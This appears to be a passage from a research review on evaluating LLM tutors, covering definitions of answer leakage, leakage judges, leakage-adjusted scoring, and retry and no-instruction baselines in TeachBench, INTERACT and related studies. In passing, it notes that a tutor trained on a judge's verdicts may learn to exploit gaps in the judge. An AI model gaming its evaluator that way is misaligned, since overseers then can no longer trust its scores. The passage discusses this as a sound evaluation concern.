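All these leakage rates depend on how leakage is defined, and published definitions differ greatly. In one dialogue from Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, a student presses the square-root key on a calculator instead of the square key and gets 9, and the problem is to find the correct answer. The number typed in was 81, so the correct answer is 81², or 6,561. If a teacher writes, "The number typed in was 81. What is 81 squared?", whether that counts as leakage depends on the definition.

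The narrowest definitions cover only the final answer. *Simulating Student-Tutor Interactions with LLMs for Multilingual Math Feedback* (2025) searched each hint for the exact answer and found it in at most about 8% of hints from a small tutor model and about 2% from a large one. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026), a study of hints that help a model search for solutions, used a language model as judge and also counted mathematically equivalent values, but allowed methods and partial set-ups. The exact search would not flag the message about 81 squared. Under the second definition, the message is borderline because "81 squared" is itself an expression equal to the answer.

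*EduFair-Bench* (2026), which compares how tutors treat students from different demographic groups, is at the other extreme. Its judge must count as leakage any content that the student should have derived: an intermediate value, the name of the key concept, part of a calculation, or a worked example with the same structure as the problem. When in doubt, the judge must choose leakage. By this standard, the message about 81 squared leaks in two ways, because it supplies an intermediate value and exposes the remaining operation. The teacher's question in the law dialogue, whether buying insurance is in itself a substantial step towards murder, would probably count too, because it clearly points to one reply.

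The strict view makes sense if the aim is to find out what the student can work out for itself. If a student solves 81² correctly after this message, the result only confirms that it can multiply. But under such a rule a teacher can do little except ask general questions, even though showing a worked step is an ordinary part of good teaching. Xu and colleagues include it among their six teaching strategies from education research, provided the teacher explains one new step and then hands the problem back. They also object that judges with broad instructions can penalise legitimate worked steps and still miss an answer that appears briefly in a long message.

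A graded scale avoids the need for a single cutoff. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026) rates each message from 1, where the tutor tells the student the answer or the next result, to 5, where it withholds the answer and asks a well-aimed question. A question so leading that its answer is obvious gets a 3. However, adjacent levels can still be hard to tell apart. In *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (2026), people agreed well on a similar scale of assistance, but most of the automatic classifier's errors came from confusing two adjacent levels.

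It seems best for a teacher-student evaluation to report at least how often the teacher states the final answer and how often it leaves the student only a trivial step. The first rate is easier to check and compare, but the second is closer to what readers want to know.

### How reliable leakage judges are

A program that searches a tutor's messages for the answer is consistent and takes little compute, but it misses "eighty-one" when the answer is 81, and it raises a false alarm when the same number appears in the problem for another reason. *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks* (Zhao, Knežević and Käser, 2026) combines a digit search with a language model. The search flags messages that may contain the answer, and the model then judges whether each one leaks it. The model removes false alarms, but it can't catch leaks that the search missed.

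Zhao and colleagues revised the judge's instructions until its verdicts matched those of human annotators. For tutor messages, the final agreement was 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is high, but it is based on 30 examples. If the same examples guided the revisions, agreement on new dialogues is probably somewhat lower.

Even a fairly accurate judge can give a misleading rate when leaks are rare. Suppose 5% of dialogues leak, and the judge catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. In 100 dialogues it will flag 4 real leaks and about 4.75 clean dialogues, so the reported rate is almost 9% and more than half of the flagged dialogues are clean. A difference between 0.9% and 5.4%, as in the PedagogicalRL results, may therefore mean little unless someone has checked the flagged dialogues by hand, though errors of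 this size couldn't account for a difference between 5.4% and 89.5%.

Training makes the problem worse, because a teacher that learns from a judge's verdicts may learn to exploit what the judge misses. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues guarded against this by using a different judge model for the test. But the new judge received the same leakage instructions, so a tutor that had found a gap in their wording could pass both judges. Adak and colleagues warn more generally that a checker may share the biases of the reward it is supposed to check. They recommend comparing the checker with human judgements and testing the tutor under attack. Leakage rises when students press for the answer, so a rate measured with a cooperative student probably underestimates leakage in real use.

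The calculator dialogue shows how hard these judgements are. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues present it as an example of good teaching by the tutor with *λ* = 0.75. The tutor led the student to 81, which was wrong, and then wrote that the correct answer would have been 81. It added that it wasn't giving the answer away, asked the question again, and praised the student for working it out alone. They present DeepSeek V3's dialogue on the same problem as a bad example because the model worked through the whole solution, but its answer was right. A judge looking for the correct answer would find no leak in the first dialogue, and the tutor's mistake would show up only in the solve rate.

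### Scoring leaking and non-leaking dialogues separately

Reporting a leakage rate alongside a gain doesn't show how much of the gain came from the leaks. Earlier research on explanations faced the same problem. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested whether a model's written explanations helped an observer predict the model's answers. An explanation that restates the answer makes prediction easy, so they separated these cases from the rest.

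Their observer was itself a language model, and it made three predictions for each question: from the question alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. If it could predict the answer from the explanation alone, they counted the explanation as leaking. Within each group, the effect of the explanations is the observer's accuracy with both minus its accuracy with the question alone. The final score is the plain average of the two effects:

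$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{effect}_{\text{leaking}} + \text{effect}_{\text{non-leaking}}\right)$$

Both groups count equally regardless of size, so a model can't improve its score just by leaking more often. On a set of common-sense questions, the adjustment reversed the ranking of explanations written by one model and by people. The model's explanations raised the observer's accuracy to 92.31%, compared with 90.11% for people's, but the adjusted scores were −1.31 for the model and 14.73 for people.

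Hase and colleagues don't regard leaking as bad in itself. By their test, about 85% of the human explanations for the common-sense questions leaked, since a good explanation often makes the answer obvious. Paid raters preferred leaking explanations, and leakage predicted their ratings better than helpfulness to the observer did. Ped-RM appears to give higher scores to tutors that withhold the answer, so a "quality" score may rise or fall with leakage, depending on which person or model assigned it.

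The same method would work for teaching. Researchers could show the student the teacher's messages without the question and see whether it can produce the answer. INT-Bench has a related check in which the student must answer immediately after the teacher's message, without further reasoning. Suppose teacher A leaks the answer in 80 of 100 dialogues, with a gain of 50 points in those and none in the others. Teacher B leaks it in 10, with a gain of 50 points in those and 25 in the rest. Teacher A has the higher ordinary gain, 40 points to 27.5, but teacher B has the higher adjusted gain, 37.5 points to 25.

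This test for leaks makes errors. Three of the researchers judged 600 cases themselves and found 428 leaks. The language model observer had missed 87 of these and flagged 45 other cases that the researchers considered clean. The equal weights cause a different problem when leaks are rare. LearnLM 2.0 Flash leaked in 0.9% of 500 dialogues, so four or five dialogues would determine half of its adjusted score. It's better to publish the two gains separately, with the number of dialogues in each group.

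Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues don't report separate gains for dialogues with and without leaks, but their totals put bounds on them. If we accept the judge's verdicts, the tutor with *λ* = 1.5 leaked in 5.4% of dialogues, which can have added at most 5.4 points to the overall gain, so at least 15.8 of its 21.2 points came from dialogues without a leak. By the same reasoning, at least 25.7 of the 36.2 points for the tutor with *λ* = 0 came from leaking dialogues. For Qwen2.5-72B, leaks could account for all of the gain or none of it.

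Reporting gains separately for leaking and non-leaking dialogues can still mislead, because the teacher partly decides which group a dialogue falls into. A teacher may give hints on the easier problems and state the answer when the student is stuck. Its non-leaking dialogues would contain mostly problems on which hints work, so it would look better than a teacher that kept giving hints on the hard ones. One remedy is to keep every question in the average and count the gain as zero wherever the teacher leaked. Teacher A would score 0 and teacher B 22.5. This penalizes a teacher that explains a problem well and confirms the answer at the end, but it compares all teachers on the same questions, and no teacher can raise its score by leaking.

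## Comparing with no instruction and with the same material without dialogue

Part of a student's gain may come from the material the lesson is based on or from the extra writing, even if the teacher never leaks an answer. Researchers separate these effects by testing the same student under several comparison conditions.

| Comparison condition | What the student can read before it answers | What a taught student's lead over this condition can include |
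|---|---|---|
| No instruction | Only the question | Every effect of the lesson |
| Material only | The topic list or text behind the lesson | The teacher's explanations, the interaction and the extra writing |
| Static lesson | A finished lesson, with no chance to reply | The interaction and the extra writing |
| Self-teaching | A dialogue in which the same model plays the teacher | Whatever a different teacher adds |

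Comparing with no instruction controls only for what the student could already do. In *Socratic Students* (Ambati, Niu and colleagues, 2025), small student models asked a larger teacher model five questions about school mathematics problems. The chance that at least one of five answers was right rose by 85 percentage points for one student and 78 for the other. But the test allowed only a final answer, without working, so before the conversation the student had to answer immediately, while afterwards it could use the reasoning in the transcript. The student had also already failed each problem five times. The 85-point gain therefore combines the teacher's help with the benefit of having any written reasoning, and probably some regression to the mean.

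Self-teaching can measure the effect of dialogue itself. One copy of a model plays the teacher and another plays the student, so the dialogue has the usual form, but neither copy should know more than the other. When Llama 3.1 70B taught a copy of itself in EducationQ, the teacher copy did have more information, because it knew whether the student's answer was wrong.

### TeachBench: teaching from a syllabus

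TeachBench, by Li and colleagues, includes all of these conditions except the static lesson, although it has self-teaching only for mathematics. Its questions come from the Gaokao, the Chinese university entrance exam.

The researchers had Gemini 3 turn the published syllabus for each subject into a tree of topics. GPT-5 added missing topics, and people checked the result. Another language model then tagged every exam question by following all the relevant branches from the top of the tree down to the most specific topics. A question about where a function is defined might get the tag "mathematics, functions, concept of a function". This left 1,089 tagged questions in seven subjects, including 166 in mathematics.

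For each question, the teacher receives only the tagged topics. It explains them in turn, may set small exercises, judges from the replies whether the student has understood, and ends the lesson by writing "teach done". Li and colleagues set a limit of 30 turns because some pairs of models kept acknowledging each other's messages indefinitely. The student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then answers the exam question with the dialogue in its context. Each teacher holds three separate sessions per question, and the student answers 64 times after each, giving 192 answers per question. The main score, pass@1, is the solve rate.

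In the material-only baseline, the student has the list of topics in its prompt, but the teacher ends the lesson before teaching anything. This baseline matters because the list itself contains a hint. The model that tagged the questions had read each question and its correct answer, so the student can see from the list which parts of the syllabus the question needs.

### Splitting the mathematics gain

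Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct was the best mathematics teacher, with a gain of 7.63 points over no instruction. Li and colleagues compare this with the gain from the topic list, but they treat the student model's lessons to itself as just another teacher's result. Subtracting each score from the next splits the 7.63 points into three parts:

| Condition | Solve rate in mathematics | Added by this step |
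|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 60.53% | |
| Topic list only | 64.90% | 4.37 points |
| Self-teaching | 66.54% | 1.64 points |
| Best teacher | 68.16% | 1.62 points |

More than half of the gain (57%) comes from the list. Li and colleagues call the list's effect "modest" and write that dialogue plays a critical role beyond it. Every teacher beat the list in mathematics, but a 7-billion-parameter model in dialogue with itself also achieved about half of the best teacher's lead over the list.

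Even the last 1.62 points may overstate the benefit of an external teacher, because they come from the best of 11 (counting DeepSeek-V3.2 twice, with and without thinking mode), and the top score in a group is usually partly due to luck. The 11 teachers averaged 67.58%, about one point above self-teaching. DeepSeek-V3.2 with thinking scored 66.54%, the same as the student teaching itself. On 166 questions, one point is fewer than two questions, so the order of the teachers is very uncertain.

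The sizes of the three parts also depend on the order in which the researchers add each kind of help. A student that already has the topic list gains 1.64 points from talking to itself. Without the list, it might gain more, because the dialogue would probably bring up some of the same topics. The first part, 4.37 points, may also include more than the effect of the list. The prompt that contains the list also tells the model that it is a student learning new material and that it should think step by step. The untaught student probably answered without these instructions, so some of the 4.37 points could come from them.

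A better teacher can add much more than this. TeachBench hides the student's attempts from the teacher. In tests by Cupiał and colleagues, where the teacher sees them, the best external teacher for each student beat self-teaching by 6 to 12 points, depending on the task.

TeachBench also can't show whether the better teachers are better at conversation. They may just write clearer explanations, which would help the student as much in a printed handout. To find out, the researchers would need the static lesson, in which each teacher writes one explanation of the same topics and the student reads it without replying.

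### How the baseline changes the result in other subjects

In physics, a student taught by GPT-5 scored 68.85%. That is 3.08 points below its score with no instruction, so GPT-5 appears to have done harm. But the student scored only 66.73% with the topic list alone, and GPT-5 improved on that by 2.12 points. The results for all seven subjects show the same kind of difference:

| Subject | No instruction | Topic list only | Taught by GPT-5 | Change from no instruction | Change from topic list |
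|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 60.53% | 64.90% | 67.63% | +7.10 | +2.73 |
| History | 77.38% | 80.28% | 82.26% | +4.88 | +1.98 |
| Politics | 78.74% | 80.84% | 81.97% | +3.23 | +1.13 |
| Biology | 78.34% | 76.45% | 77.72% | −0.62 | +1.27 |
| Geography | 80.33% | 77.81% | 77.77% | −2.56 | −0.04 |
| Physics | 71.93% | 66.73% | 68.85% | −3.08 | +2.12 |
| Chemistry | 72.15% | 66.99% | 66.46% | −5.69 | −0.53 |

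Li and colleagues conclude that models teach mathematics, history and politics well and have the most trouble with physics and chemistry. Their figures match this conclusion when the baseline is no instruction. When the baseline is the topic list, physics moves from sixth place to second, ahead of history, and biology changes from a small loss to a small gain. Chemistry is at the bottom with either baseline.

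The other two teachers that Li and colleagues tested in these subjects make the case for physics less clear. Compared with the topic list, Gemini 3 Pro added 1.05 points in physics, while Qwen3-235B lost 0.45. The average for the three teachers is 0.9 points, about the same as in biology and politics. In chemistry all three did slightly worse than the list. So the claim that teaching is harder there has some support for chemistry but little for physics. (Qwen3-235B, the best teacher in mathematics, was also the weakest of the three in all six other subjects, which is another reason not to read much into its first place.)

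Most of the variation between subjects comes from the list. Its effect ranges from +4.37 points in mathematics to −5.20 in physics, a spread of almost 10 points. GPT-5's additional effect varies by only about 3 points.

It is unclear why a list of relevant topics would make a student worse. Li and colleagues point out that physics and chemistry questions often describe complicated situations, which the student must interpret before it can apply a concept. This could explain why the list helps less in those subjects, but not why it lowers the score. The student may try to use every topic on the list, including irrelevant ones added by poor tagging. Telling a model that it is still learning the subject may also make its answers worse. Another possible cause is the extra text itself. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports lower accuracy on longer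 inputs even when the added text contained nothing distracting. But length is unlikely to be the main cause here, because those inputs ran to thousands of tokens and a topic list is short. The dialogue also adds far more text than the list does, yet it raised the physics score with two of the three teachers. Researchers could test the other explanations by keeping the student's prompt the same and swapping in the topics of an unrelated question.

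The right baseline depends on the question. A school deciding whether to use this whole package for physics should compare it with no instruction, and on these figures should not use it. Someone who wants to compare subjects or judge GPT-5 as a teacher should use the topic list as the baseline, because GPT-5 didn't choose the list and had to teach from it. Even then, a list that misleads the student may also mislead the teacher. Without self-teaching results for physics, it is also unclear how much of the 2.12 points any dialogue would have produced.

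### Adding example problems

Li and colleagues also gave three of the mathematics teachers example problems with worked solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro found or wrote three examples for each topic, ranging in difficulty from classroom exercises to exam questions, and checked them in a second pass. The student could see the topics but not the examples, so the teacher had to decide how to use them.

All three teachers did worse with the examples. GPT-5's gain over no instruction fell from 7.10 points to 4.06, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 7.60 to 3.33, and Claude 4 Opus's from 7.12 to 2.69. The topic list without any teaching produced a gain of 4.37 points, more than any of the three teachers achieved with the examples.

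After reading the dialogues, Li and colleagues concluded that examples had dominated the lessons. The teachers set problems and corrected mistakes instead of explaining the topic. In a lesson on the concept of a function, the student solved all three of the teacher's problems. The teacher praised the answers, added two comments on each, and ended the lesson. A student that can already solve the problems learns little from a lesson like this.

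That explanation is plausible, but it comes from reading transcripts, not from a further comparison. It would help to add a material-only baseline in which the student reads the example problems and their solutions without a teacher. If the student's score rose, the problem would be how the teachers used the examples, whereas if it fell, the problem would probably be the examples themselves.

### INTERACT: a written lesson or a conversation

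Mathematics students mostly know the relevant facts and have to apply them. In *INTERACT*, Kendapadi, Zaman and colleagues (2025) instead studied teachers who have information that the student lacks. They collected 1,347 items: 467 song lyrics, 346 news articles, 214 film plots, 170 academic papers and 150 images. The texts date from 2024, after the models' training cutoff, but the images came from an older collection.

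One of the articles describes how a Mars rover filmed the moon Phobos passing in front of the sun. In the static condition, the student reads a lesson that GPT-4o wrote about the article to prepare the student for any quiz on the subject. The lesson mentions that the orbit of Phobos is decaying but not what will happen as a result. When the quiz asks about the moon's fate, the student wrongly answers that it will drift off into space. In the dynamic condition, the student knows only the title and can ask five questions of a teacher that has the article. The student asks why anyone should care what happens to Phobos, learns that the moon will either hit Mars or break up into a ring, and gets the quiz question right.

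GPT-4o also wrote the quizzes, which had nine multiple-choice questions for each text and five for each image. For the texts, the researchers replaced any question that GPT-4o-mini could answer without the source, making up to five attempts. The student took the quiz before the conversation and again after each of the five rounds. It had to answer with a single letter, so it couldn't raise its score by writing out its reasoning during the test. Normally the same model played both roles, but only the teacher had the document.

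The table below shows the average quiz scores for the four kinds of text. The last column is the same model's score when it can read the document itself.

| Model | No instruction | Five questions | Static lesson | Lesson, then five questions | The document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 47.9% | 73.7% | 78.8% | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.1% | 60.1% | 70.9% | 72.4% | 85.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 60.3% | 76.8% | 80.6% | 82.9% | 91.2% |
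| Ministral 8B | 33.8% | 59.7% | 67.7% | 69.4% | 82.4% |
| Mistral Nemo | 46.8% | 70.6% | 74.1% | 76.8% | 82.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47.2% | 63.7% | 75.4% | 77.1% | 89.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 52.8% | 65.2% | 77.8% | 79.6% | 89.8% |

The conversation raised scores by 12 to 26 points compared with no instruction. GPT-4o-mini gained about 5 points per round on average. Its scores on the texts kept rising, while those on the images levelled off after a round or two. But all seven models scored 3 to 13 points higher with the written lesson than with the conversation. Kendapadi and colleagues write in their abstract that questioning can match a static lesson in as few as five turns, but on these averages it did not do so for any model. A student that had already read the lesson gained only 2 or 3 points from asking questions.

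There is some evidence of the same pattern in people. Adak and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Schmucker and colleagues in which a conversational tutor engaged learners more than reading did, but gave them no significant short-term learning advantage.

The students' questions suggest one reason for the weak result. A student that knows only a title has to guess what is worth asking. GPT-4o-mini asked what had inspired one of Kylie Minogue's songs, though the teacher had only the lyrics. For one film, it asked which themes are common in stories about hit men, apparently because it mistook the title for a general subject. The writer of the lesson, however, could read the whole document and choose the important points.

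However, the comparison somewhat favors the lessons, because GPT-4o wrote them while weaker models answered the questions. Kendapadi and colleagues provide figures to correct for this in one case. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote its own lessons, it averaged 65.4% as a student, compared with 70.9% with GPT-4o's lessons and 60.1% with the conversation. So about half of the lesson's 11-point lead came from GPT-4o being a better author, and the other half remains when the same model writes the lesson and answers the questions.

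After five further questions, the student scored about 72% whichever lesson it had started with. The questions therefore raised its score by about 6 points after the weaker lesson and only about 1 point after the stronger one. Researchers who compare a dialogue with a poor static lesson will overestimate what interaction adds.

INTERACT also shows that the material-only baseline can subtract too much. The document contains the answers, so students score higher by reading it than from any lesson about it, and every teacher would show a negative gain. Here the document's score works better as an upper limit. TeachBench's topic list names concepts without explaining them, which makes it a more reasonable baseline for a teacher. With images, however, a lesson can beat its source if the student has trouble reading the source. GPT-4o-mini scored 82% when it could see the picture and 87% with GPT-4o's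 written lesson about it.

The no-instruction scores show why the baseline needs to be measured. The filter was supposed to remove questions that GPT-4o-mini could answer without the source, and random guessing would give 25%, but GPT-4o-mini scored 71.5% on the news quizzes with no lesson. Some questions had remained after all five attempts to replace them, and a headline can reveal a lot. With the static lesson it scored 91.3%, a gain of 20 points. Relying on the filter and assuming a 25% baseline would have put the gain at 66 points.

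### Borrowed and irrelevant conversations

Kendapadi and colleagues also tested whether a student has to take part in the conversation. They gave Llama 3.1 8B the transcripts of conversations in which Llama 3.1 70B had played both roles. The smaller model scored 61.5% on average, compared with 60.6% after its own conversations. It did at least as well by only reading as by asking questions, which is evidence against the conclusion they draw from this test, that passive reading can't replace active questioning. The better-written conversations didn't help this student much. Using the larger model as the teacher also made little difference when the student already had a lesson. The student's average changed by about 0.1 points, perhaps because looking up answers in a short document requires little teaching skill.

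This makes sense for a student that learns only from the text in its context. Its questions can steer the conversation towards material it hasn't learned, but a good transcript of another student's conversation can be just as useful.

The researchers tested whether the content of the conversation mattered by giving GPT-4o-mini transcripts about a different item of the same kind, such as another film. Averaged over the four kinds of text, its score fell from 73% to 50%, almost exactly its score with no instruction, so a longer context and the form of a lesson didn't help by themselves. Scores fell similarly for students that were also supposed to have the correct lesson, which would normally have kept them near 80%. The swap probably removed the lesson along with the conversation, so this part of the experiment doesn't show how irrelevant conversation affects a student that has good material.

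TeachBench should also test students with an unrelated transcript, because self-teaching combines the effects of a dialogue's form and its content. If the student's mathematics score also rose after a lesson on the wrong topics, part of the 1.64-point gain from self-teaching would not depend on the lesson's topic. The result might well differ from INTERACT's, because a student can learn to work carefully from any mathematics lesson, while knowing the plot of one film doesn't help a student learn the plot of another.

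## Comparing with further attempts made without a teacher

In most teacher-student evaluations, the student answers a question, gets help and answers again. The second answer may be better because of the help, or only because the student had a second try. Suppose a student has a 30% chance of solving a problem on each attempt and can keep trying until a checker confirms a correct answer. Without any teaching, its chance of having solved the problem rises from 30% after one attempt to 51% after two, 83% after five and 97% after ten (1 − 0.7¹⁰).

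The no-instruction baseline can't show this, because it gives the student only one attempt. Researchers need a retry baseline, in which the same student makes as many further attempts as it did when taught, but gets no message from a teacher.

### What another attempt brings

Another attempt gives the student more computation as well as another chance to be lucky. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, tested methods that are supposed to improve a model's reasoning, such as having it criticise and rewrite its own answer. One ordinary answer might take 300 tokens, while three rounds of self-criticism might take 1,600. Mirzaei therefore compared each method with using the same amount of computation to ask the question several times and take the most common answer. Across 36 comparisons on mathematics problems, with models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, the methods were never reliably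 better than repeated sampling, and in ten comparisons they were reliably worse.

The first attempt may also have failed for reasons unrelated to the problem. In the evaluation by Cupiał and colleagues, mathematics answers must end with a single boxed result and stay within 8,192 tokens. Qwen3.5-27B solved only 12% of the olympiad problems at its first attempt, about the same as the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B. When the models were told only to revise their previous solutions, Qwen reached 62% within ten attempts and Llama reached 23%. Many of Qwen's first attempts probably failed because the answers were unfinished or badly formatted. Cupiał and colleagues warn that a very large jump at the second attempt can be a sign of this.

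Finally, the student may learn that its first answer was wrong. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, let six frontier models submit answers repeatedly and counted a task as solved if any submission was right. In one condition the models were told whether each answer was correct, and in the other they were told only that it had been saved. On the expert-level questions of Humanity's Last Exam, after the researchers removed the multiple-choice ones, repeated submission added 25.2 points with the verdict and 9.3 without it. Ruling out one answer to an open-ended question does little to narrow down the right one, but a model that knows it has failed has a reason to keep looking. The verdict mattered less on a software engineering benchmark, where repeated submission added 16.0 points with it and 12.7 without, and it made no statistically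 significant difference to final success on three other benchmarks.

A model that checks its own answers may not retry at all. One method Mirzaei tested prompts the model to check whether its answer is correct and retries only if the model answers no. The smallest model answered yes for every question.

### What a fair retry baseline looks like

Ideally, the taught student and the retrying student differ only in whether they receive the teacher's message, so they should have the same number of attempts and the same rule for stopping. If the taught student stops as soon as a checker accepts its answer, it can't replace a right answer with a wrong one, which puts a retrying student scored on its last attempt at a disadvantage. McFadyen and colleagues found that scoring the last submission instead of the best one lowered results on most benchmarks, especially on a medical one where models often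 reached a good answer and then moved to a worse one. Mirzaei cites earlier work by Huang and colleagues, who found that reported gains from self-correction frequently came from using the correct answer to decide when to stop.

What the retrying student should see is less obvious. Verma (2026) gave small models 378 Python programming tasks and up to eight retries after a failure in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*. In one condition, the model got only the original task again. In a second, it also saw its failed program and a notice that the program was incorrect. A third added the real test output, including the input that failed and the expected result. A fourth also asked the model to diagnose the mistake in words before rewriting the program.

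The smallest Qwen model, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 56.6% of the tasks at its first attempt and 68.8% after retrying with the test output. This 12.2-point gain does not show that the feedback helped, because the model also reached 68.8% with the bare notice, and 74.9% when it started afresh without seeing its failed program. Verma attributes the lower scores of models that saw their failed program to anchoring. These models wrote a nearly identical program in 33–68% of retries, compared with 2–14% when they started afresh. The penalty for seeing the failed program was largest for models with weak first attempts and had almost disappeared at 7 billion parameters, where all four conditions ended between 80% and 83%.

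Two retry baselines are useful. In the first, the student sees its failed attempt and a notice saying only that it was wrong, so the comparison isolates what the teacher's message adds. In the second, the student starts afresh, so the comparison shows whether the whole dialogue was better than asking again. A weak student could do better with a teacher than in the first baseline but worse than in the second. Starting afresh requires a temperature above 0, since otherwise the student will write the same answer every time.

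Evaluators face a similar choice about which tokens to count. They can match only the student's tokens, which tests the content of the lesson, or count the teacher's tokens as well, which tests whether the lesson was a good use of computation. Even with equal computation, the comparison is unfair if the questions favour one side. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) tries to make the comparison fair by setting a response improved twice without feedback against one whose second improvement step uses feedback. But it applies this test only to queries where feedback had already worked once and improvement without it had failed, which favours feedback.

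Researchers also need to measure the retry baseline separately for each student. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that training models with only messages such as "Let's try again" after wrong answers raised their accuracy over several turns by up to 14%. Two students with the same first score may therefore gain quite different amounts from being told only to try again.

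### Retrying, self-feedback and other teachers

Cupiał and colleagues built their evaluation around this comparison. They ran 512 episodes on olympiad mathematics (Omni-MATH), 512 on competitive programming (Codeforces), 300 on linguistics puzzles (BBEH Linguini) and 400 on puzzles that require inferring a rule for transforming grids (ARC-AGI-1). They used thirteen open models with 1 to 120 billion parameters from the Gemma 4, Qwen3.5, Llama 3 and GPT-OSS families.

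The student attempts a problem, and a program checks the answer. If the answer is wrong, the teacher reads the attempt and writes feedback. Its instructions are to identify the mistaken step and give the most useful information it can without revealing the answer. The student then tries again. An episode ends after the first correct answer or ten attempts. In the main runs, the models see only the problem and the most recent exchange.

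In the retry condition, which Cupiał and colleagues call self-refinement, the student sees its earlier attempt and an instruction to produce a corrected solution. Since the student gets this instruction only after a failure, it also learns that its attempt was wrong. In the self-feedback condition, the student model also acts as the teacher. The researchers also had all thirteen models teach every student, and picked the best teacher for each student. The table gives the average final accuracy, with the gain over the first attempt in brackets.

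| Task set | Retry | Self-feedback | Average of all teachers | Best teacher for each student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | 43.9% (+20.7) | 48.6% (+24.7) | 52.1% (+28.3) | 60.5% (+36.9) |
| Codeforces | 52.8% (+17.8) | 57.0% (+23.8) | 60.4% (+27.2) | 68.7% (+35.1) |
| BBEH Linguini | 12.0% (+7.6) | 12.6% (+9.1) | 14.4% (+10.7) | 21.6% (+17.6) |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 18.2% (+11.6) | 26.9% (+17.1) | 27.8% (+17.8) | 33.2% (+23.1) |

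Students gained about half as much by retrying without a teacher as they did with their best teachers. Without the retry condition, evaluators would have credited those teachers with the entire gain.

The last column is also somewhat too high, because the researchers chose each student's best teacher after seeing the results. If all thirteen teachers were equally good and a student's final score varied between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest of the thirteen scores would still be about 3 points above the true value on average. Choosing the teacher on half of the problems and scoring it on the other half would remove this bias. On Omni-MATH, Gemma 4 26B was the best teacher for ten of the thirteen students, which is very unlikely to be luck, so most of the lead there is probably real. The average of all teachers doesn't depend on choosing the best one, and by that measure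 teaching added between 3 and 9 points to the gain from retrying.

The averages for self-feedback combine very different results for different students. On Omni-MATH, three students (Gemma 4 26B, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B) finished 17 to 29 points higher with their own feedback than with plain retries, while the other ten did very slightly worse on average. The three that benefited had low first scores for their size, so their own feedback may have helped them mainly to finish their answers properly.

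An unexplained difference in first-attempt scores makes the comparison between self-feedback and retrying less reliable. On ARC-AGI-1, Gemma 4 31B solved 53% of the puzzles at its first attempt in the self-feedback runs but only 10.5% in the retry runs. These scores should be about equal because no feedback precedes the first attempt, so something else in the set-up must have differed. Excluding this student reduces self-feedback's lead over retrying on ARC-AGI-1 from 8.7 points of final accuracy to about 5.

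On Codeforces and ARC-AGI-1, the teacher also sees information from the checker, such as how many tests the program passed and where it first failed, which the retrying student apparently doesn't see. This information could account for part of the teachers' lead on these two sets, though in Verma's experiment it gave no measurable benefit over a bare notice that the attempt had failed. The teacher has no such advantage on the other two sets.

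The retrying student also sees its failed attempt, so anchoring may hold it back. If weak students lose 6 or 7 points this way, as Verma's two smaller Qwen models did, a student starting fresh might do as well as it would with the average teacher, but it is much less likely to do as well as it would with the best ones. Llama 3.1 8B finished at 25% on Omni-MATH by retrying and at 52% with Gemma 4 26B as its teacher.

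### How early the gains arrive

Across the four task sets, 30.5–58.1% of the total gain came on the second attempt, the first with feedback, and 70.8–86.8% came within the first five attempts. Cupiał and colleagues conclude that short dialogues with informative feedback are better training data than long ones.

Plain retrying also produces this pattern, so the pattern doesn't show that feedback was responsible. The student with a 30% chance on every attempt gains 21 points at its second attempt and 67 points by its tenth. That means 31% of its gain comes at the second attempt and 79% within the first five, and both figures fall inside the published ranges. Verma's models made about half of their total gain in the first two retries. To see whether feedback works early, researchers would have to subtract the retry curve from the taught curve at each attempt.

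### Giving the teacher the answer

Cupiał and colleagues also tested whether teachers do better when they know the answer. They used the four Gemma 4 models in every pairing and kept the last five exchanges visible. Giving the teacher the answer raised the students' final accuracy from 19.5% to 46.3% on the linguistics puzzles, but only from 36.2% to 40.8% on ARC-AGI-1. For the other two sets, they report average accuracy across all ten attempts. On Omni-MATH, this rose from 42.8% to 47.5% when the teacher had the final answer and to 47.1% when it had the full solution. On Codeforces, giving the teacher a reference solution raised it from 54.7% to 55.6%.

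The number of attempts and the stopping rule were the same whether or not the teacher had the answer, so extra attempts can't explain these differences. Even the strongest Gemma model solves only about 10% of the linguistics puzzles on its first attempt, and a teacher that can't find the answer has little basis for correcting a student. A programming teacher that can see the failed test has less need for a reference solution. But teachers that know the answer also leak it more often, so some of the 27-point rise on the linguistics puzzles may come from leaked answers rather than teaching.

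Showing the student five exchanges instead of one raised average accuracy by 9.4 points on Omni-MATH and 12.3 on Codeforces. Some of that gain could come from the student rereading its own attempts, so a retry baseline for these runs should also show five attempts.

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared feedback from a teacher with a notice saying only that the answer was wrong. The student, Llama 4 Maverick, had up to ten attempts at each question and received one or the other after each wrong answer. The teacher, GPT-4.1 mini, had the correct answer and the worked solution, but a filter masked the final answer in its feedback. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, the student reached 73.3% with feedback, 26.7 points (eight problems) more than with the notice. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it reached 96.5% with feedback,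 10.6 points more than with the notice.

GPQA questions have four options, so a student told only whether each answer is right could reach 100% by elimination, but Llama 4 Maverick reached only about 86% when told its answers were wrong. On other multiple-choice sets, Jiang and colleagues saw models return to the same one or two options even after being told they were wrong. A teacher may therefore help partly by getting the student to stop repeating wrong answers.

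### EducationQ: fourteen teachers and no retry condition

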